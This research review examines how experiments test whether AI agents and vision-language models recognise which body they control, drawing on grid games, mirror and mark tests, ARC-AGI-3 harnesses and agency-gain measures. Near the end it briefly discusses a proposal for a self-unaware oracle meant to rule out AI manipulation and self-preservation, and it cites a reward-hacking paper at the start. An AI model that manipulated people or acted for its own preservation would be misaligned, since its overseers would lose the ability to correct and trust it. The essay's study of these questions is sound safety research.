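Many grid worlds for language models tell the model which symbol it controls, so it doesn't have to work this out. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, the prompt identifies the symbol "A" as the model. Even so, in one episode the model wrote that it was directly below a clear gap when it was still below a lava tile, and it moved up into the lava. A model that does badly in a text grid may therefore have misread the columns rather than picked the wrong body. Experimenters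 can check this by running the same game with the avatar labelled.

### Self-orienting in a grid world

*Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models*, a workshop paper at the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, withheld the label, as De Freitas and colleagues did with people. GPT-4o, which answers directly, was nearly optimal. The reasoning model o4-mini was not, but o3, another reasoning model, could self-orient. The paper attributes o3's advantage over o4-mini to more advanced training methods, such as backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier reasoning step and corrects it.

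This explanation is plausible, but the three models differ in other ways too. OpenAI offered o4-mini as a smaller and cheaper model than o3, so it could have failed because of its size. An experimenter could test whether reasoning does harm by running a single model with and without it. Comparing the model with the ideal observer could then show whether the reasoning led to uninformative key presses or to wrong conclusions from informative ones.

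GPT-4o's result also does not show whether it worked out the strategy or recalled it. An experimenter could test this by making each key alternate between two directions. Repeating a key would then make the player's square change direction, so a model that had only learnt to reject squares that change direction would reject its own square.

### Finding one's own colour in a mirror

In *MIRROR on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put eight vision-language models in simulated rooms. Each model controlled a humanoid robot and saw the room from the robot's viewpoint, with the robot's own body out of sight. At every step, the model received the current picture, its position and a written history of recent steps. It could move forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, or end the trial. To succeed, it had to end the trial at whichever of three coloured cubes matched its body.

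The experiment had five conditions:

- In the basic condition, the room contained an unlabelled mirror.
- In the no-mirror condition, nothing in the room revealed the robot's colour.
- In the false-statement condition, the room had a mirror, but the prompt began by giving the robot the wrong colour.
- In the condition with other robots, between one and six of them appeared both in the room and in the mirror, sometimes in the same colour as the model's robot.
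- In the clutter condition, objects and moving robots partly hid the reflection. There were no cubes to choose from, and the model's final statement of its own colour determined success.

Besides success, Ziliotto and colleagues recorded whether the mirror came into view before the model ended the trial, and whether the model ever named its true body colour. They also counted premature claims, which they call confabulation, where the model names a body colour before the mirror has come into view or in a trial where it never does.

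| Model | Mirror | No mirror | False statement | Other robots | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma4 26B | 12 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 12 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 |

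*Successful trials out of 21, worked out from the rates and standard errors that Ziliotto and colleagues report. Choosing a cube at random would succeed in about 7 trials in each of the first four conditions.*

With a mirror and no complications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a success rate of 0.905 and Ministral 3 14B had 0.095. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view at some point in every trial, but its success rate was 0.571. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that such models find the mirror but fail to extract and use the information in it.

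Their other measurements suggest that using the information was the bigger problem. Gemma4 26B named its true colour at some point in 19 of the 21 trials. It ended only 15 trials and chose the right cube in 12, so in six of its nine failures it never made a choice. Ministral named its true colour in 14 trials but ended only three, two of them correctly. Naming the right colour once is a lenient measure, because a model can change its answer at every step. Still, Ministral's score reflects trouble finishing the task at least as much as trouble recognising its reflection.

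Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful model, named a colour before seeing the mirror in 13 of the 21 basic trials. In the trials without a mirror, it named a colour every time and still chose the right cube in 11. It can't have identified itself, so it must have guessed or used some unintended clue. Random choices would do at least this well about 6% of the time, and the experiment included eight models, so luck is a reasonable explanation. The wording may have encouraged these guesses, because the model was still told to choose based on "mirror evidence" when there was no mirror. But it was also told to keep exploring while uncertain.

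The false statement reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's successes from 19 to 3, although the model had the mirror in view in every trial. It named its true colour in only six trials, so what it said usually did not match the mirror either. The mismatch between words and actions was clearer in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named its true colour in 20 trials but chose the wrong cube in eight of the 15 trials it ended.

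These failures may come more from trust in the prompt than from poor perception. The false colour appeared in the system prompt, where developers put instructions they expect a model to follow, so a model might recognise its reflection and still defer to the prompt. An experimenter could separate these explanations by putting the same false statement on a sign in the room, where the model has less reason to believe it.

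### Which reflection obeys

The condition with other robots is the closest to a game with decoys. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 15 trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus succeeded in 14 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only nine trials when alone with the mirror, but with so few trials, the improvement could be due to chance.

In principle, a model could find its reflection by moving and watching which figure moved with it, but the setup made this awkward. The model received one picture at a time, and its only record of earlier pictures was its own written descriptions. It would have had to write down where each figure stood, move, and compare the next picture with its notes.

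The models could also succeed in easier ways than by using contingency. A viewer who faces a flat mirror squarely sees her own reflection straight ahead, so a model can use this fact to find itself in a single picture. And if another robot has the same colour, a model that picks that robot's reflection instead of its own will still choose the right cube. The best scores therefore show that these models can find their colour in a crowd, but not that they use contingency to do it. A better test would replace the mirror with a screen showing the model's robot live beside recordings of other robots, all in different colours, and would give the model several successive pictures at once.

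In the clutter condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 10 trials and no other model succeeded in more than five. Ziliotto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to cope with a partly hidden reflection. But they had also changed the task. They now asked the model to explore the room and observe the other robots, and no longer asked it to find out its own colour, although the required answer format included a field for identification. Most models failed by not committing to a colour, as we might expect if the task hadn't made it clear that they needed one.

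### Withdrawing the hints

*MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such hints matter by adapting the mark test for 18 vision-language models. A fixed camera shows a body with a mark on it, a mirror in front of the body, and a hand that the model can move in six directions. The model succeeds if it brings the hand close enough to the mark using at most ten steps more than the shortest path requires. The test has four levels, which use the same physical scenes but give the model progressively less information in the prompt.

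| Level | What the prompt reveals | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is a mirror and the mark is on the model's body; it also gives a template for reasoning step by step | 50% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 1 | There is a mirror and the mark is on the model's body | 27% (GPT-4.1) |
| 2 | The mark is on the model's body | 0% |
| 3 | Neither fact | close to 0% |

*Results from Guo and colleagues. People succeeded every time.*

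Every model's success rate fell to zero when the prompt didn't mention the mirror. At Level 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved the hand closer to the mark on 51% of its steps, compared with 49% across all levels for an agent that moved at random. The models could use some knowledge of mirrors when the prompt mentioned one, but they didn't apply it when they had to notice the mirror themselves. Success in the rooms used by Ziliotto and colleagues may likewise have depended on the words "mirror evidence" in the task.

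Many of the smaller models did worse than random movement on the benchmark's combined score. Guo and colleagues trace this to models that keep steering towards the reflected body instead of the real one. Contingency alone can't correct this mistake, because the real hand and its reflection both respond to every command. Gold and Scassellati's robot Nico similarly classed its reflection as "self". The model also has to work out which hand is in the room. The direction of movement is a clue, since the reflected hand moves towards the real one when the real one moves towards the glass.

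The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models might not need the hints. Scores on tests of unfamiliar environments have changed a lot within a few months.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems handle new problems. Each game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that the agent isn't told what the objects represent, what its inputs do or how to complete a level. The inputs may include directions, clicks and an action specific to the game. An agent earns credit only for completed levels, with later levels counting for more, and it earns less if it takes more actions than a human baseline.

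In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Cheaper models remain far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scoring 2.82%.

Today's best models also learn the games quickly. The human baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models could solve the games.

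Memory had a large effect on the results. A harness is the program around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 98.6% at the same level of reasoning effort in a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Lehmann and Vahdati cite an even wider range for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, from 38.3 in a simple harness to 100 in harnesses that people had helped to refine. A model may therefore score low because the harness discarded what it had learnt about its controls, rather than because it failed to learn them.

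### When the avatar is one unknown among many

In ARC-AGI-3, players have to find out what they control, among other things. For *Sensi*, Arjmandi (2026) built an agent that kept a written list of its conclusions. In a game called LS20, the list had 15 entries. One identified a blue platform with a red top as "our player", and four others gave the direction for each movement key. An agent could get the first of these facts right and the others wrong. In a later version of Sensi, the model that compared successive pictures often misjudged positions and movements, and could report a leftward move as a rightward one. In a separate step, the same model judged how well the agent had learnt the game, but it checked only whether the agent's conclusions were consistent with one another. This version completed no levels, while the earlier one completed two, but the two versions also used different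 language models.

A model can misidentify its avatar when it confuses a new game with a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for example, interpreted LS20 as the paddle game Breakout. ARC Prize found that such confusion led models to waste actions on controls the new game didn't have.

In the game KA59, the player can switch control between two characters. Opus 4.7 concluded that a click teleported the character it was already controlling. If clicking is how the player switches, then under either theory the keys will next move a character at the clicked location. The player can tell the theories apart by checking whether a character remains in the old place. Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with its mistaken theory, then failed the second, which required a better understanding of the game. Completing a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows which body it controls, or even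 how many it could control.

### Playing through a program of the game

*Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a game by writing a program to imitate it. The program takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid. Before the agent makes a real move, the program must reproduce every change the agent has seen so far. If it gets any of them wrong, a language model repairs it. The agent then uses the program to search for a short route to a possible goal and follows it one action at a time, stopping as soon as a prediction fails.

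Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin completed 179 of 183 levels and scored 93.3. Skoutnev and colleagues compare this with 7.8 for the same model playing directly, but that figure matches ARC Prize's score on games that are not public, so the two scores may not be comparable. The same agent without its loop of checking, exploring and planning is a fairer comparison, and it completed 148 levels. The rules were easier to learn than the goals, because every action tests the program's rules but only a completed level confirms a goal. Even so, Twin's first proposed goal was right in 156 of the levels it completed.

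Twin's program does not need an entry for the avatar. A rule that a certain block moves left after a certain action is enough for planning, whether or not that block is labeled as the player. Like the ordinary POMDP, the program can represent the identity of the agent's body as one more fact about the world.

Twin would have trouble with the four-squares game, however, because it assumes the world is roughly deterministic. Even a program that correctly encoded which square the player controls and what each key does would predict the moves of all three random decoys correctly only once in 64 attempts. Twin would therefore stop after almost every move to repair a program that could not be improved. It would do better to predict only what its actions affect, as AC-State does. ARC-AGI-3 has deterministic rules, so high scores on it don't show how well an agent handles randomly moving decoys.

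### Can we separate the avatar from the rules?

To find out when people discover their avatar, we need to know what they think as well as what they press. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The data cover 144 completed games by 64 people and 250 runs by language models. The researchers catalogued 354 rules and marked when each first took effect and when the player first showed understanding of it. Code inside the games detected when rules took effect, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the transcripts and actions to infer when players understood them. The researchers checked 100 of these inferences and found 97 correct.

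These annotations don't separate finding the avatar from learning the controls. One rule in the game BP35 is that pressing "left" moves the player one cell left if that cell is clear. Someone who understands this rule knows both which object is the player and what the key does, but the annotations have no label for knowing only one of these. People also began with an advantage, because a tutorial had introduced the arrow keys as directional controls, whereas Twin and Sensi had to learn what each action did.

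The average times are too coarse to fill the gap. On average, people recognised a rule 90.8 actions after it first took effect, compared with 24.4 for models in specialised harnesses. These averages cover every kind of rule, while finding an avatar might take two or three presses. They also depend on what a player puts into words, and a model can evidently play well without writing down what it knows. GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 games in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning, but its public records showed recognition of only 41% of the rules it could have observed. In the standard harness, it completed 12 games and its records showed recognition of 78%.

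The study offers some evidence about prior knowledge. People recognised 4% of rules before those rules first took effect, while the model setups recognised between 6% and 13%. Liu and colleagues caution that this early recognition could come from the opening picture or from earlier levels, so it doesn't show that models had seen the games in training. Of the actions people took to gain information, 41% explored something unfamiliar without a particular hypothesis, compared with 11% for models. Part of this gap may come from the labelling, since another 36% of the models' information-seeking actions combined several purposes.

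Researchers could use the same recordings to study self-orienting directly. They would need to mark both when a participant first refers to an object as herself and when she first predicts correctly what a key will do. The game G50T would be a good place to start, because a grey clone in it replays the player's moves. One participant at first described the clone only as following them, which distinguished it from the player's own character but didn't explain what made it move.

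## What success rates and adaptation speed show about a self-model

To infer a self-model from a high score, an experimenter has to show that the agent did better than chance and that it did so by steering the right avatar. The experimenter also has to show that the agent picked that avatar because of how the avatar responded to its actions, and that it kept this information and used it to choose later moves. Even then, the agent might represent the avatar as just another object on the screen, and not as itself. A success rate is direct evidence only of whether the agent did better than chance, and it needs correcting even for that purpose.

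### Success corrected for guessing

Suppose an agent knows which of *k* avatars is its own in a share *p* of trials and picks one at random in the rest. Its success rate is

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*,

which gives

*p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*).

After correction for guessing, a success rate of 70% means that the agent knew its avatar in 60% of trials if there were four avatars, but in only 40% if there were two. The correction also magnifies random error. Over 100 trials, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which the correction doubles to about 9.2 points when there are two avatars.

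A corrected score can also be negative. An animal that picks its own cursor over a single decoy in 30% of trials scores −40%. As with the chimpanzees that did worse than chance, a negative score doesn't mean the animal can't tell the cursors apart.

The formula assumes one guess per trial. If the agent has time to try *g* of the *k* avatars, it will find the right one by luck with probability *g*/*k*, which should replace 1/*k* in the formula.

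### Two agents with the same success rate

In one possible test, the goal is in the middle of a grid, and four squares start six cells away from it, one on each side. The agent controls one of the squares and knows what each key does. After every six presses, all the squares return to their starting places, and the agent still controls the same one. To reach the goal, it has to press one particular key six times in a row.

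One agent ignores the screen. It presses "right" six times, then does the same with "left", "up" and "down", and always succeeds by the fourth attempt. Another agent compares every square's movements with its own presses. Its first attempt is a guess, but by the end of that attempt it almost certainly knows which square it controls, so its second attempt succeeds. If the experimenter allows four attempts, both agents have a success rate of 100%.

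| Agent | Success in one attempt | In two | In four | Average presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the screen | 25% | 50% | 100% | 15 |
| Compares movements with presses | 25% | 100% | 100% | 10.5 |
| Recognises its square by a faint tint | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6 |

*Success of three agents in the same game, ignoring the tiny chance that a random decoy matches six presses in a row.*

With a limit of two attempts, chance is 2/4, so the agent that ignores the screen has a corrected score of zero and the agent that compares movements has a corrected score of one. With four attempts, any agent can pass without looking at the screen, so chance is 100% and the formula would divide by zero.

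Speed distinguishes the agent that ignores the screen from the agent that uses the tint, even when their success rates don't. An ideal observer averages 10.5 presses because it can only guess on the first attempt. The agent that ignores the screen takes 4.5 more presses than the ideal observer. The agent that uses the tint takes 4.5 fewer, which is a sign that it had information the experimenter meant to withhold.

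An average over only the finished trials overstates the performance of an agent that completes the easy levels and gives up on the hard ones. Experimenters can avoid this by reporting the share of all trials the agent had finished after each number of presses.

### Measuring recovery after a change

Recovery time is the number of actions between a change and the point at which an agent's performance reaches a chosen level and stays there. That level should depend on the best performance still possible after the change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses grid worlds, sorts changes by whether they lengthen the best solution (a "barrier"), shorten it (a "shortcut") or leave its length the same (a "delta"). Even an agent that adapts perfectly to a barrier will never regain its old speed, while an agent that hasn't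 noticed a shortcut may match its old speed from the start.

*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) proposes five measures for systems that keep learning, but reports an unsuccessful attempt to add a measure of recovery after a drop in performance. One of the five, sample efficiency, accounts for both the level where performance settles and the experience needed to reach it. It makes sense to consider both for recovery too, since an agent that quickly settles at a poor level hasn't recovered.

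Adaptation speed has to be measured separately from the size of the initial drop in performance. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) measured how much agents' past experience raised their scores before and after a change in their environment. Changes to the environment's structure and changes to the agents' tools at first cut this advantage by similar amounts, 35.98 and 36.63 points. By the fourth task after the change, the advantage was 0.16 points below its old level for structural changes and 8.69 points below for tool changes.

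*Marti-5* (2025) describes a program that looks for a "self" in its input and separates it from the rest of the world. The program learns faster and performs better than its predecessor, which couldn't do this. That is some evidence that a self-model can help an agent learn faster. To infer a self-model from fast recovery, however, one also has to rule out other causes. An agent can adapt without detecting or describing what has changed, as the six-legged robot did when it tried one gait after another.

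We can learn more by comparing an agent's recovery speeds after different changes than from any one speed. An agent that stores its body and its control mapping separately should recover quickly when either one changes. By contrast, the agent in the earlier example that learns only from reward needed nearly 300 presses to recover from a swap of keys but none to recover from a change of square.

### Other explanations for a good score

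The experimenter can rule out a fixed visual cue, such as the tint, by giving the agent control of a different square without changing the picture. An agent that relies on the tint will keep trying to steer the tinted square. The same switch also rules out cues from the starting place or the drawing order.

The agent that ignores the screen has a policy that works whichever avatar it controls. A tester can detect this by limiting the number of attempts, or by checking whether the agent chooses different keys when it controls a different square in an otherwise identical trial.

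A stricter control deals with both explanations. In a game with two squares, one on each side of the goal, the experimenter chooses the agent's opening press. In one trial the agent presses "up", and in another it presses "down". In both, the left square moves up and the right square moves down. The pictures are identical, but the agent controls the left square in the first trial and the right square in the second, so it should next press "right" in the first and "left" in the second. The experimenter also runs trials in which the left square moves down and the right square moves up. Across all these trials, the agent can work out the correct next press only by combining the pictures with its opening press.

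An agent could pass even this test with a general ability to learn rules, treating its key press as one more event in the world. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* examines this kind of learning. Its planning task requires the agent to make part of a grid match a goal state, but not to say which object it is.

To check whether general rule-learning explains the agent's success, the experimenter can add a second game in which another player controls one square and that player's key presses appear on the screen. The agent steers its own square in the first game and names the other player's square in the second, so a fair comparison would also ask it to name its own. Its own presses should appear on the screen too, so that both games present the evidence in the same form. If the agent does equally well in both, general rule-learning explains its success. If it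 does reliably better with its own presses, it benefits from something about them that the screen doesn't show.

Fast adaptation may also be a practised routine. If training included all 24 control mappings, the agent may have learnt a response to each. The dissertation on sudden change therefore requires that the agent has never trained on the changed environment. An experimenter could train an agent on swaps of opposite keys and test it on mappings that rotate every direction by 90 degrees. She could also include what the dissertation calls a nuisance change, such as a new background colour, which leaves the best solution unchanged. An agent that has learnt to restart its search whenever anything looks different will waste key presses after such a change.

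Practising changes in training doesn't rule out a self-model, however. Some walking policies learnt to infer the dimensions of their bodies because they were trained with many different bodies. If an agent adapts only to changes it has practised, its ability is narrow, but the agent may still be using information about its body.

### Agency gain

These controls test what information an agent uses, but not how the agent stores it. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studies this in a recurrent network with 192 units and fewer than 100,000 parameters. The network receives a signal with four channels, each made of two sine waves and noise, and learns to predict the next values. It also produces an action, and the simulation adds twice that action to one channel, so the network causes some of the change in the signal.

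Ye defines agency gain as

*A* = Err_world − Err_self.

Err_self is the squared error of a predictor that receives the network's state and action. Err_world is the squared error of an otherwise identical predictor that receives only the state. If these errors are 0.2 and 1.0, the gain is 0.8, and knowing the action removes 80% of the error. In Ye's main set-up, knowing the action removed an average of 84% over five runs. One could make the same calculation for each avatar in the grid game. With random decoys, knowing which key the player pressed improves predictions only for her own square.

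A large gain doesn't show that the network has learnt to act with any purpose, because knowing the action removed 98.8% of the error even when the actions were random. When Ye trained the network to increase the gain, it settled on a nearly constant action and the gain disappeared, because a predictor can learn a constant effect without being told the action. A second check replaces the predictor's copy of the action with zero and measures how much the error grows. It didn't guard against this problem, because the error grew about 140-fold in some of the runs with a constant action.

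Ye's most striking result is that the network kept encoding whether it was acting after training ended, but only when the actions were its own. In a three-channel version, the network acted in bursts, and an extra training signal pushed it to encode whether it was acting at that moment. The control replaced the network's actions with noise that had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before) but did not depend on the network's state. With the training signal, a classifier could tell from the network's state whether an action was under way with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 91.9% in the control. Ye then removed the signal, fixed all the weights and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy stayed at 94.9% in the network whose actions were its own and fell to 53.9%, close to chance, in the control.

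Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own acting only while this helps it to predict. The matched noise is a good control because it rules out that any signal with the same statistics would have done as well. But since the weights were fixed, the representation's usefulness could not have preserved or erased it during those 5,000 steps. At most, its usefulness had shaped the weights beforehand in a way that kept the later activity stable. Ye reports several random seeds only for a comparison of ways to choose actions, so the contrast probably rests on one run per condition.

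A related experiment tested whether the network kept a record of having acted recently. Even when Ye trained it directly to do so, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's state) recognised only 12.3% of the moments within 50 steps of the end of a burst. Ye calls this an "encoding gap", in which a system corrects its predictions for its own actions without keeping a readable record of having acted. The figure rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network a running average of the size of its recent actions as an extra input. That average is close to the answer itself, so the improvement mainly shows that the network can retain information it is given.

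The network is tiny and the signals are simple, so larger systems might not have this gap. In most of the experiments, actions took effect immediately. Ye tried extending the work to a two-dimensional grid, which would have been closer to the games with squares, but five versions failed to learn purposeful movement. The network also could not tell which of several other agents had caused a change.

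### Detecting agency and acting on it

A self-model must also influence behaviour. In a follow-up, Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's comparison of two predictors in a small simulated agent and added a slow form of learning. Each experience changes the agent's lasting parameters by an amount proportional to

Own × Agency × Salience.

These three factors, each between 0 and 1, represent whether the experience belongs to the agent, whether the agent caused it, and whether it matters. They are multiplied together, so if any one is zero, the agent learns nothing lasting from the experience.

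The agent had to avoid an action that was comfortable at first but did harm later. Han compared a version with slow learning to one without it, over 40 random seeds. Their agency gains were nearly the same, at 0.828 and 0.825, and both always avoided the harmful action while they had a memory of past episodes. After Han erased that memory, the version with slow learning still always avoided the action, and the other never did. In a larger task with five actions and 24-dimensional observations, the avoidance rates after erasure were 0.74 with slow learning and 0.00 without it.

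Detecting agency changed behaviour permanently only when it was coupled to slow learning. The design partly explains this, because without slow learning the agent could store what it had learnt only in its episodic memory. Still, the experiment shows that two agents can be equally good at detecting what they cause and later behave completely differently.

Self-orienting doesn't require a change that lasts this long. If each level assigns a new body, a permanent record of the old one would do more harm than good. But experimenters could use the same erasure to find out where an agent stores which body it controls. If they wipe its short-term memory in the middle of a level and it has to search for its square again, it had stored that information in short-term memory and not in its weights.

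### Swapping the attribution

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose an experiment that isolates the step from recognizing that an object obeys key presses to recognizing that it obeys one's own. It is meant for agents with stored memories, such as those built on language models. The experimenter takes an event or a commitment from the agent's memory and attributes it either to the agent or to a matched other agent, without changing the agent's other memories or its goals. If self-attribution affects how the agent decides, the swap should change decisions that depend on the agent's own history but not comparable decisions about the other agent.

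In the grid game, the agent's record might contain several entries like "you pressed 'left' and the second square moved left". In the swapped version, another player pressed the keys. An agent that understands the difference should steer the second square in the original version and treat it as a decoy in the swapped one. An agent that only looks for a square that responds to somebody's key presses will try to steer it in both.

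The word "you" alone could produce this result, since language models are trained on many texts in which "you" marks what the reader should act on. Yoshizawa and Kanai therefore suggest counterbalancing names and pronouns. For example, the agent could be told at the start that it is "K7" in half the trials and "M2" in the other half, and the record would then use only those names.

Yoshizawa and Kanai's rival hypothesis is generic agency, the ability to pursue goals and plan for reasons. They argue that an agent with only this ability should make the same choices whether a commitment was its own or someone else's. That prediction doesn't carry over directly to the grid game, because any competent planner would use information about who made the presses as ordinary evidence. The swap can show that a planner represents the difference between its own actions and another's, but not that it has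 the continuing autobiographical self that interests them. They have not yet run their experiment, and they expect many current agents with memory to pass its basic version.

### Does passing require a self-model?

An agent that passes the test with identical pictures has a self-model in a minimal sense. In De Freitas and colleagues' account, the minimal self depends on a "tag" that marks the represented body as the agent, and an agent that passes must have something with the same function. It sees the same pictures in both trials but makes opposite moves, so its internal state must differ between them. That difference depends on what its own action caused, and it guides the next move. The same holds for a language model that keeps the information in its context, if we count the context as part of the agent.

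A theorem about more general agents points in a similar direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can achieve many goals made up of up to *n* steps, and whose chance of success is never less than (1 − δ) times the best possible. They prove that one can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

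√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where P is the true probability. For an avatar that moves as commanded 85% of the time, an agent with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 would reveal this probability to within about 0.05. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its first move shows which one it is more likely to achieve, and many such choices pin down the probability.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover the game with four squares, because it assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and that the rules never change. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals one step away, no method can recover a model of the environment from its policy. A player who has found her square needs to know little more than which key to press next, so short games are weak evidence of a rich model. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees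 only a model of the environment, in which the avatar may be just one of the moving parts.

On the deflationary reading, agents that pass these tests have shown only contingency detection. Similar doubts surround the mirror test. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) recounts an early robot study which suggested that the mirror test may only measure how well an agent adapts to new kinds of visual feedback. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020) describes a robot that uses its prediction errors to work out which visual changes it caused, and hypothesizes that an agent can partly pass the mirror test without being conscious of itself.

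The two readings differ more over the definition of a self-model than over the evidence. Once the controls have ruled out other explanations, an agent that detects which body responds to its actions, and acts on that information, has a self-model in the minimal sense, but not necessarily a lasting body schema.

Differently organised networks can produce identical behaviour. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found their large, stable group of neurons in the controller trained on several behaviours but not in one trained only on walking, although both walked successfully. In the first layer, this group grew to about 80 of the 150 neurons. An experimenter who measured only walking would have had no reason to suspect that the two controllers differed.

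### Why a failure proves little

An agent that fails a test may have a self-model but be unable to use it in that test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn that a language model's poor performance doesn't always mean it lacks the ability being tested. The task may make unrelated demands. For example, language models often appear to know more grammar when researchers compare the probabilities they give to a correct and an incorrect sentence than when researchers ask which sentence is better. A language model may also have too little computation to reach an answer, or a memorised response may interfere with a general method it has learnt.

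In the grid game, a language model might misread the columns, run out of room to reason, or fall back on the rules of a familiar game. Asking it which square it controls also requires it to put the answer into words, so experimenters should look at the probabilities it gives to each key as well. Even a confident answer would be poor evidence, because vision-language models sometimes name a body colour before they have seen a mirror.

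This matters most to people who want a system with no self-model. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes building a system that predicts and answers questions about the world but has no concept of "me" in its world model. The post argues that such a system would be safe because it seemingly could not engage in manipulation or self-preservation without knowing that it exists as a computation in the world. One commenter agreed that it would probably be safe but said nobody could tell in advance whether a system would be self-unaware. The commenter added that knowing one affects the world often helps in predicting it, so training can favor the self-model that the design is meant to leave out.

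A failed self-orienting test should give such a developer little reassurance. A system trained only to predict text has never had keys to press, and it may fail because the controls are unfamiliar or because it has no drive to reach the goal. The failure would mean more if the same system could identify the square another player controls. That would show it can read the grid, remember key presses and compare them with movements, so its difficulty would be with its own actions. The developer should also try to help the system succeed by giving it more time to reason, a clearer display and a little training. If a few examples are enough, the system may already have had most of the abilities it needed.

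Searching the network for a self-model has a similar limitation, because a probe finds only information in a form it can decode. Ye's network adjusted its predictions to account for its own actions, even though the probe found hardly any record that the network had just acted.
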